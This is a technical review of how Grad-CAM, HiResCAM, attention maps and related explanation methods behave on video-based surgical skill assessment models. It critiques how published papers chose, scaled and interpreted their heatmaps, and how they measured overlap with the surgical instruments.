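In the example, HiResCAM gives $(3,-2)$. These values add up to the score and have the right sign at both positions. If the score were $3A(1) - 3A(2)$, the average gradient would be zero, so the Grad-CAM map would be blank, while HiResCAM would give $(3,-6)$.

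In a skill classifier, the two positions could be two moments in a trial. Fast movement might raise the network's predicted skill at the start of the trial and lower it at the end. Grad-CAM with one weight for the whole recording would colour both moments alike.

Draelos and Carin prove that if a single dense layer follows the last feature maps, the HiResCAM values add up to the logit minus the bias, in two or three dimensions. If the network pools before that layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the same map up to a constant. They list ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet among the networks that pool first. I3D is an inflated GoogLeNet, so the choice of method makes little practical difference for it, provided the developer uses the last convolutional layer. The networks at risk of the error are those that treat positions differently after the feature maps, through dense layers on unpooled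 maps, recurrent layers or attention. HiResCAM also has no guarantee if there is more than one dense layer.

Most other variants share Grad-CAM's problem. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) shows that Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are each defined with one weight per feature map, and it reports heat in a part of the image that the test network could not use.

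The error is hard to spot by eye. Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on a network with one dense layer and no pooling, for which HiResCAM is exact. They showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps and collected five answers to each question. For dogs, workers judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. They judged Grad-CAM more focused on the dog in 53% of answers and HiResCAM in 26%. Workers showed the same preference for most of the 20 object classes. The less faithful map looked more plausible, so asking surgeons which heatmap looks better could select the wrong method.

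### Transformer tokens

A transformer stores each token as a list of numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, developers treat each entry in the list as a feature map and arrange the tokens on the grid their patches came from. For video, the grid also has a time axis, as in Cheng and colleagues' 8 by 14 by 24 grid.

Many transformers also have a class token, an extra token that gathers information from the patches and is the classifier's only input. After the last block, changing a patch token can no longer affect the logit, so its gradient is zero and a map that averages the patch gradients at that point is blank. Developers have to compute the map at an earlier layer of their choice.

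In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible maps for one model and one image. The tensor can come from several places inside each block, the weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or of the class token, and a standard image transformer has twelve blocks. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

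Few papers give enough detail to tell which map they show. Wall and colleagues found that, of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, 58% cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Just 15% justified adapting the method to transformers or cited earlier work on doing so. Without such detail, researchers can pick the best-looking map, perhaps without meaning to. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* reports that good transformer maps were "rare" and that its examples came from whichever attention block gave a coherent result for each image.

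Video papers also differ in which layer they use for Grad-CAM. *TraCE* (2026), a method for explaining video models through concepts, takes its maps from the tenth of twelve blocks in one video transformer and from the 39th block in another. It uses the maps only as illustrations.

Cheng and colleagues describe their method more explicitly than most. They use the video encoder's output tokens, average the gradients and drop negative sums. Their model passes all the tokens through an attention layer, so the gradients don't vanish. But attention can weight tokens unequally, and averaging the gradients can then mislead.

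The quantity they explain also affects what the colours mean. Their model compares a video with written descriptions of skill levels, and the map shows what brought the video close to the nearest description. If a clumsy performance is closest to the description of level 1, the hot areas are evidence of poor skill. They also average the maps over all rubric items, so a single picture can mix evidence for a high score on one item with evidence for a low score on another.

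### Display choices

Two people can start from the same map and publish very different pictures.

Grad-CAM drops negative values from its maps. Selvaraju and colleagues tested this step on ImageNet photographs, where the error in locating the object was 59.7% with it and 75.0% without it. They reason that negative areas probably belong to other objects in the picture, which makes sense for finding a dog in a photograph that also contains a cat. On an "expert" map, though, the negative areas are useful feedback. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe how to show these areas by reversing the sign of the gradients, so that the map displays what counts against the class.

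*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) instead keeps positive and negative values in one map for image transformers. Its test removed image patches in order of importance and measured how much faster the network's score fell when the most important patches were removed first. The gap was 0.382 on ImageNet, against 0.369 for the best competing method. This suggests that keeping the negative values does not make the map less faithful, at least for photographs.

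A timeline of frame averages also depends on whether the software removes negative values before or after averaging. Suppose a frame has two cells with values 3 and −3. Their average is 0, so the frame had no net effect on the logit. If the software sets the negative value to 0 first, the average becomes 1.5, and the timeline highlights a frame whose evidence cancelled out.

Next, the software enlarges the map. Selvaraju and colleagues interpolate linearly between cells, and Stergiou and colleagues use smooth curves in time as well as space. For I3D, this turns 8 time steps into 64 frames. If one cell has the value 0 and the next has the value 1, the video shows heat rising gradually over 0.8 seconds. The network did not compute this rise, but a viewer could easily mistake it for a response to the instrument's movement.

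The usual rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 is

$$G'(i) = \frac{G(i) - \min G}{\max G - \min G}$$

In a video, the minimum and maximum can come from each frame or from the whole clip. Here is a made-up clip of three frames with two cells each:

| Frame | Map values | Scaled per frame | Scaled over the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

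With scaling per frame, all three frames look identical, although the peak in frame 3 is 100 times as strong as the one in frame 1. Such a video can suggest where evidence was strongest within a frame, but it doesn't show which moments mattered. Scaling over the clip preserves the comparison between moments, but one extreme value can push everything else to the low end of the color scale. If the map still contains negative values, the formula turns 3, 0 and −2 into 1, 0.4 and 0, so an area that contributed nothing gets a mid-range color.

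The threshold determines how much of the map counts as hot. Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes around areas above 15% of the maximum. Cheng and colleagues instead keep a fixed share of the pixels. They use the hottest 10% to measure overlap with instruments but show the hottest 25% in their pictures, "for visibility", so the pictures highlight two and a half times the area used in the measurement. A fixed share also produces a hot region of the same size every time, even if the map is nearly flat.

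### Maps that jump between frames

Heatmaps of video often shift abruptly from one frame to the next. *Temporal Explainable AI Models for Surgery Evaluation* (Amjad, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM maps for a class were inconsistent across consecutive frames, as were maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. The paper is part of a surgical skill project, but this finding comes from applying three image networks (VGG-16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) to driving footage, and the paper does not quantify the inconsistency. Amjad had tried only LRP and a related concept-based method on surgical recordings, so the finding is a reason to check Grad-CAM on surgical video but does not show how it behaves there.

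Amjad treats the jumps as a shortcoming of the explanation methods. *Context-Aware Network Based on Multi-scale Spatio-temporal Attention for Action Recognition in Videos* (2025) attributes similar jumps in a competing action-recognition model's maps to the model's own "unstable temporal focus". The maps alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because an image network that handles each frame separately may in fact use different cues in neighbouring frames.

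The similarity between Grad-CAM maps of consecutive video frames can depend heavily on the layer used to compute them. Noh and Chan (2026), in *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation*, trained networks with a recurrent layer to outline the left ventricle in heart ultrasound videos, using five frames at a time. For the same networks and videos, the correlation between maps of consecutive frames was 0.09 to 0.31 at the inner layers and 0.92 to 1.00 near the output.

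Part of the difference comes from how Noh and Chan made the maps. The inner maps show how each of five frames affected one outline, and the places that matter can differ between frames. For the maps near the output, they ran the network again for each frame, with that frame's own outline as the target. They conclude that their measures can't distinguish an unstable explanation from a real change in what the network computes.

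A steady heatmap can also be a poor one. *Insights from Visual Cognition* (2026) shows two scenes in which Grad-CAM maps of Video Swin, the type of transformer that Hoffmann and colleagues tested on AIxSuture, stayed fixed on the centre of the image whether the camera or the object moved. The paper promotes a rival model, and its choice of scenes may be unflattering to Video Swin. Still, surgical cameras usually point at the operating field, so a map with a fixed central hot spot would look sensible in almost any frame.

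### Methods designed for video

Several recent methods try to handle time explicitly. For transformers, the common approach is to combine attention weights with gradients. *SoccerLens* (2026) extended an established method of this type, which covered only attention within frames, to include attention between frames. *Emoception* (2026) combines gradient-weighted attention across the layers of a video transformer, because a full backward propagation of relevance would have required too much computation.

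*FuseMamba-VD* (2025), a model that detects violence in video, has one branch that processes space first and another that processes time first. Grad-CAM gave diffuse maps for the time-first branch, so the paper used Grad-CAM++ for that branch only. Sharper maps are not necessarily more faithful to the network. In a test on images, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) degraded a network until it could no longer classify anything, then compared its maps with those from before the damage. A high correlation between the two means that the maps depend little on what the network learned. The correlation was 0.68 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.92 for Layer-CAM, a related method.

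*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison on video. It studies VideoMamba, which scans a video's tokens in sequence and keeps a running state, much as an LSTM does. The backward scan ends at the first frame, just before the classifier reads the state. The READ method splits that state into one contribution per token and estimates how much each contribution moved the logit. The split is exact within each block of the network but only approximate across blocks.

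They compared READ with Layer-CAM, which weights each position by its own gradient. On 300 Kinetics clips of everyday actions, Layer-CAM's map peaked on the first of 16 frames in 86.7% of cases, compared with 28.0% for READ and about 6% expected by chance. They also used instructional videos in which annotators had marked when a step takes place. Depending on model size, the peak frame fell within the marked step in 18% to 37% of clips for Layer-CAM, 44% to 52% for random maps, and 53% to 59% for READ.

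A network may use frames outside the marked step, so a map that misses the step isn't necessarily wrong. VideoMamba may also rely on its first frame more than on others. But when Trędowicz and colleagues removed and inserted frames in the order each method ranked them, Layer-CAM's order predicted the effect on the network far less well than READ's did. On the instructional videos, Layer-CAM scored 0.06 and READ scored 0.30, where higher is better. Much of the first-frame heat therefore probably came from the direction of the scan. MambaLRP, a version of LRP adapted to this type of network, was better than READ at ranking regions within frames.

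Layer-CAM timelines can be untrustworthy even though the method doesn't average gradients over positions. For a skill classifier with a recurrent or scanning layer, a quick check is to count how often the timeline peaks at the very start or end of the recording. If it does for most surgeons, whatever they were doing at the time, the timeline may reflect the order in which the network reads the video more than what happened in the operation.

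## Published heatmaps of surgical models and how their authors read them

Papers on surgical skill models mostly support their heatmaps by showing examples from one or two recordings and explaining the hot areas in terms a surgeon would recognise.

### Colours along a path

In 2018 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues illustrated their method with one trial by subject H, a novice in JIGSAWS. They coloured the path of the surgeon's left-hand control and wrote that the red stretches were the main reason for the "novice" rating. A year later, *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* added an expert's trial for comparison and identified the hot stretches of subject H's path as part of the gesture "pulling suture". The paper suggests that maps like this could show young surgeons which movements mark them as novices.

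The map doesn't fully support this reading. It has one value per moment for the whole robot, because the last layer's filters combine all 76 motion variables. A red stretch on the left hand's path could therefore come from what the right hand was doing at the time. Each value also depends on only 0.23 seconds of movement, so the network responds to a fragment of the pull rather than to the whole gesture. The map also doesn't show whether the pull was too slow, too jerky or simply in an unusual place, which a trainee would need to know.

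Experts pull sutures too, so the claim about subject H needs a comparison across surgeons. Human annotators have labelled the gestures in JIGSAWS, so it would be easy to average the map over each gesture in all 39 suturing trials and see whether pulling stands out for novices. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues didn't report such a comparison, but they acknowledged that expert surgeons should check whether the model had found the main reason for a rating. Zhang's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Deep learning-based automated and objective assessment of operative skill in surgery*, describes what it calls the first comparison of explanation methods for skill models in a realistic application.

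VBA-Net rates the pattern-cutting exercise using much less information than the robot provides. One network finds the scissors and the grasper in the video. The skill classifier receives only the two tools' horizontal and vertical positions, once per second. It distinguished passes from failures with 95.5% accuracy in cross-validation on 2,055 trials by 21 medical students, and with 87.6% accuracy on 307 trials by 12 new people.

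*Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning* shows the maps for one failed trial, which took 256 seconds and scored 16.8, and one passed trial, which took 105 seconds and scored 170.7. The developers used the videos to decide where to put arrows on the maps:

| Trial | Arrow | What the developers saw in the video |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 | The student gave up on the first half of the circle after several attempts, and moved the grasper to a new part of the gauze |
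| Failed | 2 | The student struggled to cut the second half |
| Passed | 3 | The student used the grasper effectively, without unnecessary grips |
| Passed | 4 | The student cut the second half quickly and smoothly |

Much of this was not in the classifier's input. The coordinates don't include the gauze, so a failed cut appears only as scissors staying in roughly the same place. They give one position per second, which can't show a tremor or a brief slip, so "smoothly" can't mean that the movement was free of either. Both tools share the same map values, which the developers drew in two colour schemes, so the heat at arrow 3 could reflect the scissors as easily as the grasper.

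VBA-Net's map cannot show reliance on the background, because the classifier doesn't receive the background. This protects the model from visual shortcuts, but it also means that the heat could only be drawn on the tools, so its location is not evidence that the model prefers tools to background.

Models trained on tool coordinates can also learn shortcuts. VBA-Net's videos come from a training box with a constant camera view, but in a real operation the camera moves, and panning or zooming changes the coordinates of a stationary tool. Lavanchy, Zindel and colleagues (2021), in *Automation of surgical skill assessment using a three-stage machine learning algorithm*, used instrument positions to separate good from poor skill in videos of gallbladder removal, with 87% accuracy. If someone drew a heatmap along one of those instrument paths, a red stretch could reflect the camera operator's movements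 rather than the surgeon's.

### Heatmaps from a different network

Atroshchenko, Korup and colleagues (2025) published a heatmap that readers could easily attribute to the wrong model. In *Artificial intelligence-based action recognition and skill assessment in robotic cardiac surgery simulation*, they trained two networks at Aalborg University Hospital on videos of surgeons operating on pig tissue. One recognises whether the surgeon is suturing or dissecting, and the other rates the surgeon as "novice" or "expert". Both combine convolutional layers with an LSTM.

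The action network was 93% accurate on the test set. The skill network averaged 79% in cross-validation, with folds ranging from 55% to 99.9%, but only 56% on the test set. It classified every novice clip correctly but only one in ten expert clips. The published figures imply that about half of the test clips came from novices, so labelling every clip "novice" would have scored about 51%. The skill network's average certainty was nevertheless 95%.

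Atroshchenko and colleagues had data from only four experienced surgeons. They put at least one in each of the training, validation and test sets and kept each person in one set, so the test set contained one or two. The recall of one in ten is therefore weak evidence about experienced surgeons in general, but it does show that the network could misclassify a new surgeon with high confidence.

The abstract reports the accuracy of both networks and then describes where Grad-CAM showed "the algorithm" focusing. The heatmaps highlighted the needle, thread and instrument tips in suturing clips, and the tissue in dissection clips. The figure shows only the action network. A reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the skill network also focuses on relevant areas, but the paper contains no heatmap for that network.

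The action network's map can't replace the missing map of the skill network, even though the two networks have the same design. A needle helps to distinguish suturing from dissection because it is used only in suturing. Novices and experts both use needles, so a skill network has to rely on some other difference. A map of the skill network might have been more useful, because it could have suggested what made the expert clips resemble a novice's work.

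### Frames chosen for their heat

Authors also choose which frames to print. Nguyen, Khairnar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Extended KAFR*, trained a 3D convolutional network to recognise the seven phases of a gallbladder removal. This task differs from rating skill, but the paper is unusually clear about how the frames for its heatmaps were chosen. For each of two samples, the figure shows the four frames with the strongest Grad-CAM activation from a 16-frame clip.

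Nguyen and colleagues observe that the heat falls where instruments touch tissue and stays in place across neighbouring frames. They take the lack of heat at the image's edges as a sign that the model is robust to background distractions.

KAFR saves computation by tracking the instruments and giving the network only frames selected for tool motion, so the clips mostly show instruments at work even before the frames are ranked by activation. The figure then leaves out the 12 frames in each clip with the weakest activation, so a reader can't tell whether the heat drifted to the edge of the image in those frames. Stability over time is also hard to judge from four frames chosen for strong activation, and a 3D network's coarse map changes slowly anyway once software has enlarged it.

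To support the claim that their model is robust to background changes, Nguyen and colleagues would have to change the background and measure the effect on the predictions. Heat in the centre is weak evidence, because a map that always highlighted the centre would look right in most surgical videos.

The network's mistakes would have made more informative examples. One of its best-performing versions labelled 11% of the clipping and cutting phase as gallbladder dissection, and maps of those frames could have helped identify features the two phases share. VBA-Net's two examples are also both correct predictions, from near opposite ends of the scoring range. At 95.5% accuracy, the model misclassified roughly 90 trials that could have been mapped instead.

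### Explaining a map after watching the video

Someone who has already watched the video can usually find a reason for a hot spot. Suppose awkward moments fill 40% of a failed trial, and a worthless map has six hot spots in random places. The probability that at least two of them land on awkward moments is

$$1 - 0.6^6 - 6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6^5 \approx 0.77$$

About three times out of four, an author could put arrows on two matching hot spots and have a convincing figure. This would be even easier for a passed trial, because most of the trial is competent work. These numbers are invented, but they show why a match means little unless we know how many hot spots there were and how often they would have matched by chance.

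The explanations are also flexible enough to fit opposite results. *Accurate and interpretable evaluation of surgical skills from kinematic data* maps two OSATS items for one knot-tying trial by subject E. The map for "suture/needle handling" has fewer red stretches than the map for "quality of the final product". The paper's explanation is that judging the final product requires attention to the whole trial, while handling is more specific. If the maps had come out the other way round, it would also have sounded reasonable to say that the surgeon handles the suture throughout the trial, whereas the quality of a knot depends on the moment when it is tightened. The paper could have shown 618 maps (103 trials with six items each), and a pattern in two of them may not hold for the rest.

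*Towards Unified Surgical Skill Assessment* (2021) reports both individual examples and overall correlations for the same model, which produces score curves over time instead of heatmaps. In a video of simulated suturing, the curve for surgical events falls when the right robot hand misses while the surgeon is tightening the suture. In a video of a real operation, it falls when bleeding starts. Yet every correlation between surgical events and the model's output was below 0.1. The curve can fall at one bleed even if bleeding has little to do with the model's ratings overall, so the two videos alone could not have shown how weak the correlations were.

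The paper also correlated the output with gestures, and "pushing needle through tissue" ranked first. It describes this gesture as intuitively critical for suturing. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues instead identified pulling the suture as the important gesture. They used a different model, so both findings could be correct. But a surgeon could probably explain why either gesture matters, so a plausible explanation adds little support for either finding.

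The motion studies and the Aalborg and KAFR papers do not state what pattern would have counted against their maps. The VBA-Net paper states a hypothesis for a separate masking test, but not for its reading of the two examples. One simple check would be to give a surgeon the video and a map from another trial, stretched to match the video's length. If the surgeon can explain the wrong map just as easily, the explanation of the right one has little value.

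### A hot corner in cataract surgery

Hira, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, used 99 videos of capsulorhexis, the step of cataract surgery in which the surgeon makes a circular opening in the capsule around the lens. Their network has an attention layer that weights each region of a frame before passing the features to an LSTM. They hoped these weights would help explain the ratings, but noted that they hadn't examined whether the attention maps were correct.

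Wan, Peven and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill*, reproduced the network and looked at its maps. In one frame with no instrument in view, attention concentrated around the bottom left corner. They argue that a model whose attention falls on irrelevant regions is unlikely to work well on new data.

They then tested the network on 51 videos recorded at the same institution a few years later. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen expert video a higher score than a randomly chosen novice video. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The network's AUC fell from 0.82 on the original videos to 0.37 on the later ones.

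Wan and colleagues also trained versions whose attention had to match the positions of the instrument tips, which an annotator had marked by hand in every twelfth frame of the original videos. One type adds up the features of all regions, weighted by attention. Another passes on only the region with the most attention. The table compares several of their LSTM models, some of which also weight moments in time:

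| Attention within the frame | Attention over time | AUC, original videos | AUC, later videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned freely | Yes | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Trained on tips, weighted sum | Yes | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Trained on tips, weighted sum | No | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Trained on tips, top region only | Yes | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Trained on tips, top region only | No | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| None | Yes | 0.88 | 0.50 |
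| None | No | 0.87 | 0.47 |

These results don't establish that the hot corner caused the failure, though it was a good reason to investigate. The models without spatial attention also dropped to chance, so something else must have changed between the two sets of videos. The later videos were more than twice as long on average, and all the surgeons in them were trainees. Only five of the 51 videos had an "expert" rating, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC of 0.37 runs from 0.06 to 0.68.

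The attention on the corner may even have been harmless. These are attention maps, and the softmax forces the weights in each frame to add up to 1, even when there is no instrument to attend to. The weight could then fall on a corner whose features have almost no effect on the rating. Class activation maps don't have this constraint, because every position can contribute zero.

After the network was trained on the instrument tips, its attention was low across the whole frame when no instrument was present. Wan and colleagues consider their approach explainable because its attention focuses on the most informative regions. However, the training rewarded attention near the instruments, so heat there mainly confirms that this part of the training worked. It doesn't show that the network has learned to recognise skill from the instruments.

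Still, the frame without an instrument is a better test than most published examples. If a skill model responds only to the instruments, the map should show no heat in such a frame, and researchers can make that prediction before looking at it. Many pictures of hot instruments wouldn't prove the claim, but a single clear hot spot on an empty background would refute it if the map is faithful. Most surgical recordings contain a few moments like this, so other researchers could easily run the same check.

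### Where to look in a long recording

The best argument for publishing individual heatmaps is that they suggest hypotheses to test. The red stretches in subject H's trial suggest comparing how novices and experts pull a suture. VBA-Net's developers noticed that the student in the failed trial moved the grasper in a way they hadn't seen in passing trials. Researchers could count how often this movement occurs in the full dataset and test whether altering the grasper's coordinates changes the rating. Both ideas can be tested without assuming that the heatmap is right.

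Maps could also save reviewers time. VBA-Net's developers propose using them to draw an examiner's attention to particular parts of a video. If the examiner watches the whole recording anyway, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds, so even a moderately reliable map could be worth having.

The risk is greater if the map is used to select what the examiner sees. *Video-based Formative and Summative Assessment of Surgical Tasks using Deep Learning* also suggests that heatmaps could lead to automated editing of surgical videos. Yet it criticises assessment from edited videos, citing studies in which this produced inflated scores and weaker evidence of validity than assessment from complete recordings. If a map failed to highlight a serious error, automated editing could remove the error from the video, and the examiner would have no way of noticing.

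## Comparing heatmaps with instruments and with experts' annotations

Measuring the overlap between heatmaps and instruments over a whole dataset shows how often the heat falls on the instruments, which a few selected heatmaps can't show. It also leaves researchers less room to come up with an explanation for each hot spot after watching the video. Dang and colleagues printed hand-marked frames above their heatmaps but compared the two only by eye. Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap in every trial and also reported how well the same models rated skill.

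### Measuring the overlap

Cheng and colleagues' method, Predictive Rubric Alignment (PRA), turns the written description of each skill level into a vector (a list of numbers). The model then predicts another vector from the video. The skill score depends on where this vector falls along a path from the vector for level 1, through level 3, to level 5. The comparison model uses the same encoders but learns to match videos with descriptions. It measures the similarity between the video's vector and each description's vector, then converts the similarities into probabilities.

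For the heatmap test, they trained both models on only two AIxSuture items, instrument handling and knowledge of the procedure. They then ran the models on JIGSAWS without further training. The JIGSAWS trials show robot arms instead of students' hands, and none of their six rating items was among the two used in training. The comparison had four steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each of the six items, average the maps and enlarge the result to the size of the frame.
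2. Keep the hottest 10% of the pixels in the centre frame of each of a trial's eight clips.
3. Outline the instruments and suture with two existing networks, one that finds objects from text prompts such as "suture thread" and one that traces their edges. Leave out the background, the practice pad, the coloured clamps and the tube used in knot tying.
4. Divide the area that the hot region and the outlined region share by the area they cover together. This is the intersection over union (IoU).

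This gives 312 frames for suturing and 288 for knot tying. The table shows the overlap next to the rank correlation between each model's scores and the expert's global rating scores. The correlation is 1 if both put the trials in the same order. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| | Correlation, suturing | Correlation, knot tying | IoU, suturing | IoU, knot tying |
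|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| Trial duration alone | 0.342 | 0.723 | – | – |
| Description matching, score from path | 0.247 ± 0.018 | 0.310 ± 0.041 | 0.024 ± 0.019 | 0.021 ± 0.008 |
| Description matching, score from probabilities | 0.319 ± 0.029 | 0.351 ± 0.167 | 0.088 ± 0.077 | 0.061 ± 0.048 |
| PRA | 0.272 ± 0.144 | 0.252 ± 0.126 | 0.185 ± 0.122 | 0.140 ± 0.101 |

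### What an IoU of 0.185 means

An IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the frame the instruments and suture fill. If they fill a fraction $m$, a random 10% of the pixels shares an area of about $0.1m$ with them, and the two regions together cover $0.1 + m - 0.1m$. The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.1m}{0.1 + 0.9m}$$

Setting this to 0.057 gives $m \approx 0.12$, and 0.060 gives $m \approx 0.13$, so the outlined objects fill roughly an eighth of the frame.

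This also gives the highest possible IoU. The hot region is slightly smaller than the outlined one, so the IoU is highest when the hot region lies entirely inside the outline. It is then $0.1/m$, or about 0.85 for suturing and 0.77 for knot tying, assuming that the outlined area is similar in every frame. The practical limit is probably lower, because the heatmap's cells are too coarse to follow a suture thread.

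The share of the hot region that falls on the outlined objects is easier to picture. With $J$ for the IoU, it is

$$\frac{J\,(0.1 + m)}{0.1\,(1 + J)}$$

For PRA, the instruments and suture make up about 34% of the hottest area in suturing and 28% in knot tying, against 12% and 13% by chance. This is two to three times what random pixels would give, but about two thirds of the hottest area is still elsewhere.

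The spread between seeds is a bigger problem. For PRA on suturing, the standard deviation is two thirds of the average of 0.185. A rough 95% confidence interval from the three runs is about 0.185 ± 0.30, which easily includes the chance level. The average is encouraging, but a developer who trained the model once could get a map that overlaps the instruments far less.

The description-matching model's overlap also depends on how its score is computed. In suturing, the overlap was 0.088 when the score came from the probabilities and 0.024 when it came from the path. This may be because Cheng and colleagues kept the training checkpoint with the lowest validation error, and that checkpoint can differ between the two ways of scoring.

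They attribute PRA's greater overlap to its training objective, which they expect to preserve more spatial detail. However, two other differences between the models could each change the maps. PRA normalises its attention because standard attention over some 20,000 video tokens was nearly uniform, and its Grad-CAM maps explain a distance between vectors rather than a similarity.

### More overlap without better ratings

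Cheng and colleagues write that PRA "is not the most accurate model, but it looks at the relevant visual cues". Its average correlations were lower than those of the version of the description-matching model that used probabilities, at 0.272 against 0.319 for suturing and 0.252 against 0.351 for knot tying. The gaps are small compared with the spread between seeds, so PRA may not be worse. But there is no sign in these results that more heat on the instruments comes with more accurate ratings.

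Both models did worse than ranking the trials from shortest to longest, which gave a correlation of 0.342 for suturing and 0.723 for knot tying. The models couldn't use duration, because they receive a fixed number of clips and no information about how long the trial lasted. Duration isn't necessarily a shortcut, since "time and motion" is one of the items on the rating form. But a skill classifier that can't beat a ranking by duration adds little to the assessment, regardless of which regions its heatmaps highlight.

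Duration can also influence a model's predictions without appearing on its heatmap. In *ExpOS*, Papo, Smoller and Laufer (2026) trained models on 221 videos of surgical residents performing three open-surgery tasks. The models combine an attention-weighted summary of hand and tool movements with separate numbers for the whole video, including completion time. The researchers measured how these numbers affected the predicted score using SHAP, a method that compares predictions with and without each feature. Completion time ranked first among the whole-video features for fascial closure (stitching the tough layer of the abdominal wall) and was also influential in the other two tasks. Because completion time enters the model after the attention step, the attention timeline cannot show its effect.

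### What heat on an instrument can show

If a network had a single feature map that responded to metal, its class activation map would highlight the instruments in every frame, and its IoU with the instruments could be close to the maximum. But novices and experts both hold instruments, so the network would give them nearly the same rating whenever the same amount of metal was in view. To assess skill, a network has to respond to how the instruments move, and smooth and clumsy movements can cover the same pixels.

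Overlap is better evidence when the task is to name the instrument. *SurgXBench* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models that link images with text on frames from gallbladder operations, and measured the share of each heatmap's hottest area that fell inside boxes around the instruments. In one example, a model trained on surgical videos correctly identified a grasper with more confidence than two general models, but its heatmap matched the instrument less well. The grasper itself is the obvious evidence for that label, so the mismatch is a reason to suspect the model used something else. *SurgXBench* also includes an occlusion test, which is a more direct way to find out what a model relies on.

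Some of the evidence for skill may lie outside the instruments. Two of the six JIGSAWS items are "respect for tissue" and "quality of the final product". The pad and the tube stand in for tissue, but Cheng and colleagues left both out of the target region. If a map correctly highlighted a tear in the pad, its IoU would fall. Averaging the items' maps also hides whether each one highlighted the right place.

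Very low overlap can be more informative than high overlap. The description-matching model's path-based maps covered the instruments and suture less than random pixels did, yet its scores still correlated positively with the expert's. Either the model found something related to skill elsewhere in the frame, or the maps did not show what it used. Running the model again with the instruments masked would help to show which explanation is right.

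### Why attention weights are different from contributions

Several surgical models produce heatmaps from attention weights instead of class activation maps. In the simplest case, the network gives each position $i$ a weight $a_i$, adds up the positions' features $x_i$ using these weights, and applies a linear layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$:

$$z = \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot x_i) + b$$

An attention map displays each position's attention weight, $a_i$, while a class activation map would display the position's contribution to the logit, $a_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a position raised or lowered the rating. A position can also have a large weight when its features barely affect the rating, as may have happened with the hot corner in the cataract video.

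*Semantic RGB-Depth Based Surgical Skill Assessment in Microscopic Stereo Videos* (Mao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that makes this distinction explicit. The model has separate streams for the grasper, the scissors and the anatomy, and gives each stream a local skill score at every moment. Each local score is multiplied by its attention to give its contribution to the final score. Suppose there are only two moments, one with attention of 0.7 and a local score of 0.1, the other with attention of 0.3 and a local score of 1.8. They contribute 0.07 and 0.54. The total of 0.61 is above the model's threshold of 0.5 for "expert", and almost 90% of it comes from the moment with less attention.

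Mao and colleagues used 33 videos of three attending surgeons and three residents performing microsurgery on pig larynges. An attending surgeon who hadn't taken part looked at spatial attention maps from four trials and found the highlighted instrument tips and pivoting regions clinically plausible. But the software drew each map only inside the outline of its instrument, so the maps couldn't have highlighted the background. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights can't establish what caused a rating, and plan to test this by altering the highlighted regions.

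Their attention averages also show why instrument overlap is a questionable target. The full model placed 47% of its attention on anatomy, 28% on the scissors and 24% on the grasper. A simple instrument-overlap score would count the attention on anatomy as misplaced, yet the model classified 31 of the 33 videos correctly when tested on surgeons absent from its training data.

A version that used only depth information also classified 31 videos correctly, but its attention peaked almost exactly at the last frame in residents' videos and, on average, near the middle in attending surgeons' videos. The final frames of residents' videos might contain a cue unrelated to skill, or the pattern might come from how the network processes time. The attention timeline was useful because it gave a reason to investigate that the accuracy alone did not.

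### Training attention to follow the instruments

To train attention on the instrument tips, Wan and colleagues divided each frame into the cells of the network's feature map and marked every cell that contained a tip. They then trained the network on two losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{skill}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{Dice}}$$

The first term penalises wrong skill ratings. The second becomes smaller as the attention overlaps more with the marked cells.

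This training produced mixed results on the later cataract videos with the LSTM models described earlier. Wan and colleagues repeated it, replacing the LSTM with either a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, or a transformer. The table shows the AUC (0.5 is chance) on the later videos.

| Network | Attention learned freely | Trained on tips, weighted sum | Trained on tips, top region only |
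|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| GRU | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

On the original videos, all nine models scored between 0.82 and 0.86. On the later set, the same training on instrument tips with the weighted sum led to an AUC of 0.67 in one network and 0.23 in another. Some of this variation is surely noise, because the later set had so few expert videos. Even so, training attention on the instruments clearly did not guarantee that a model would work on new recordings.

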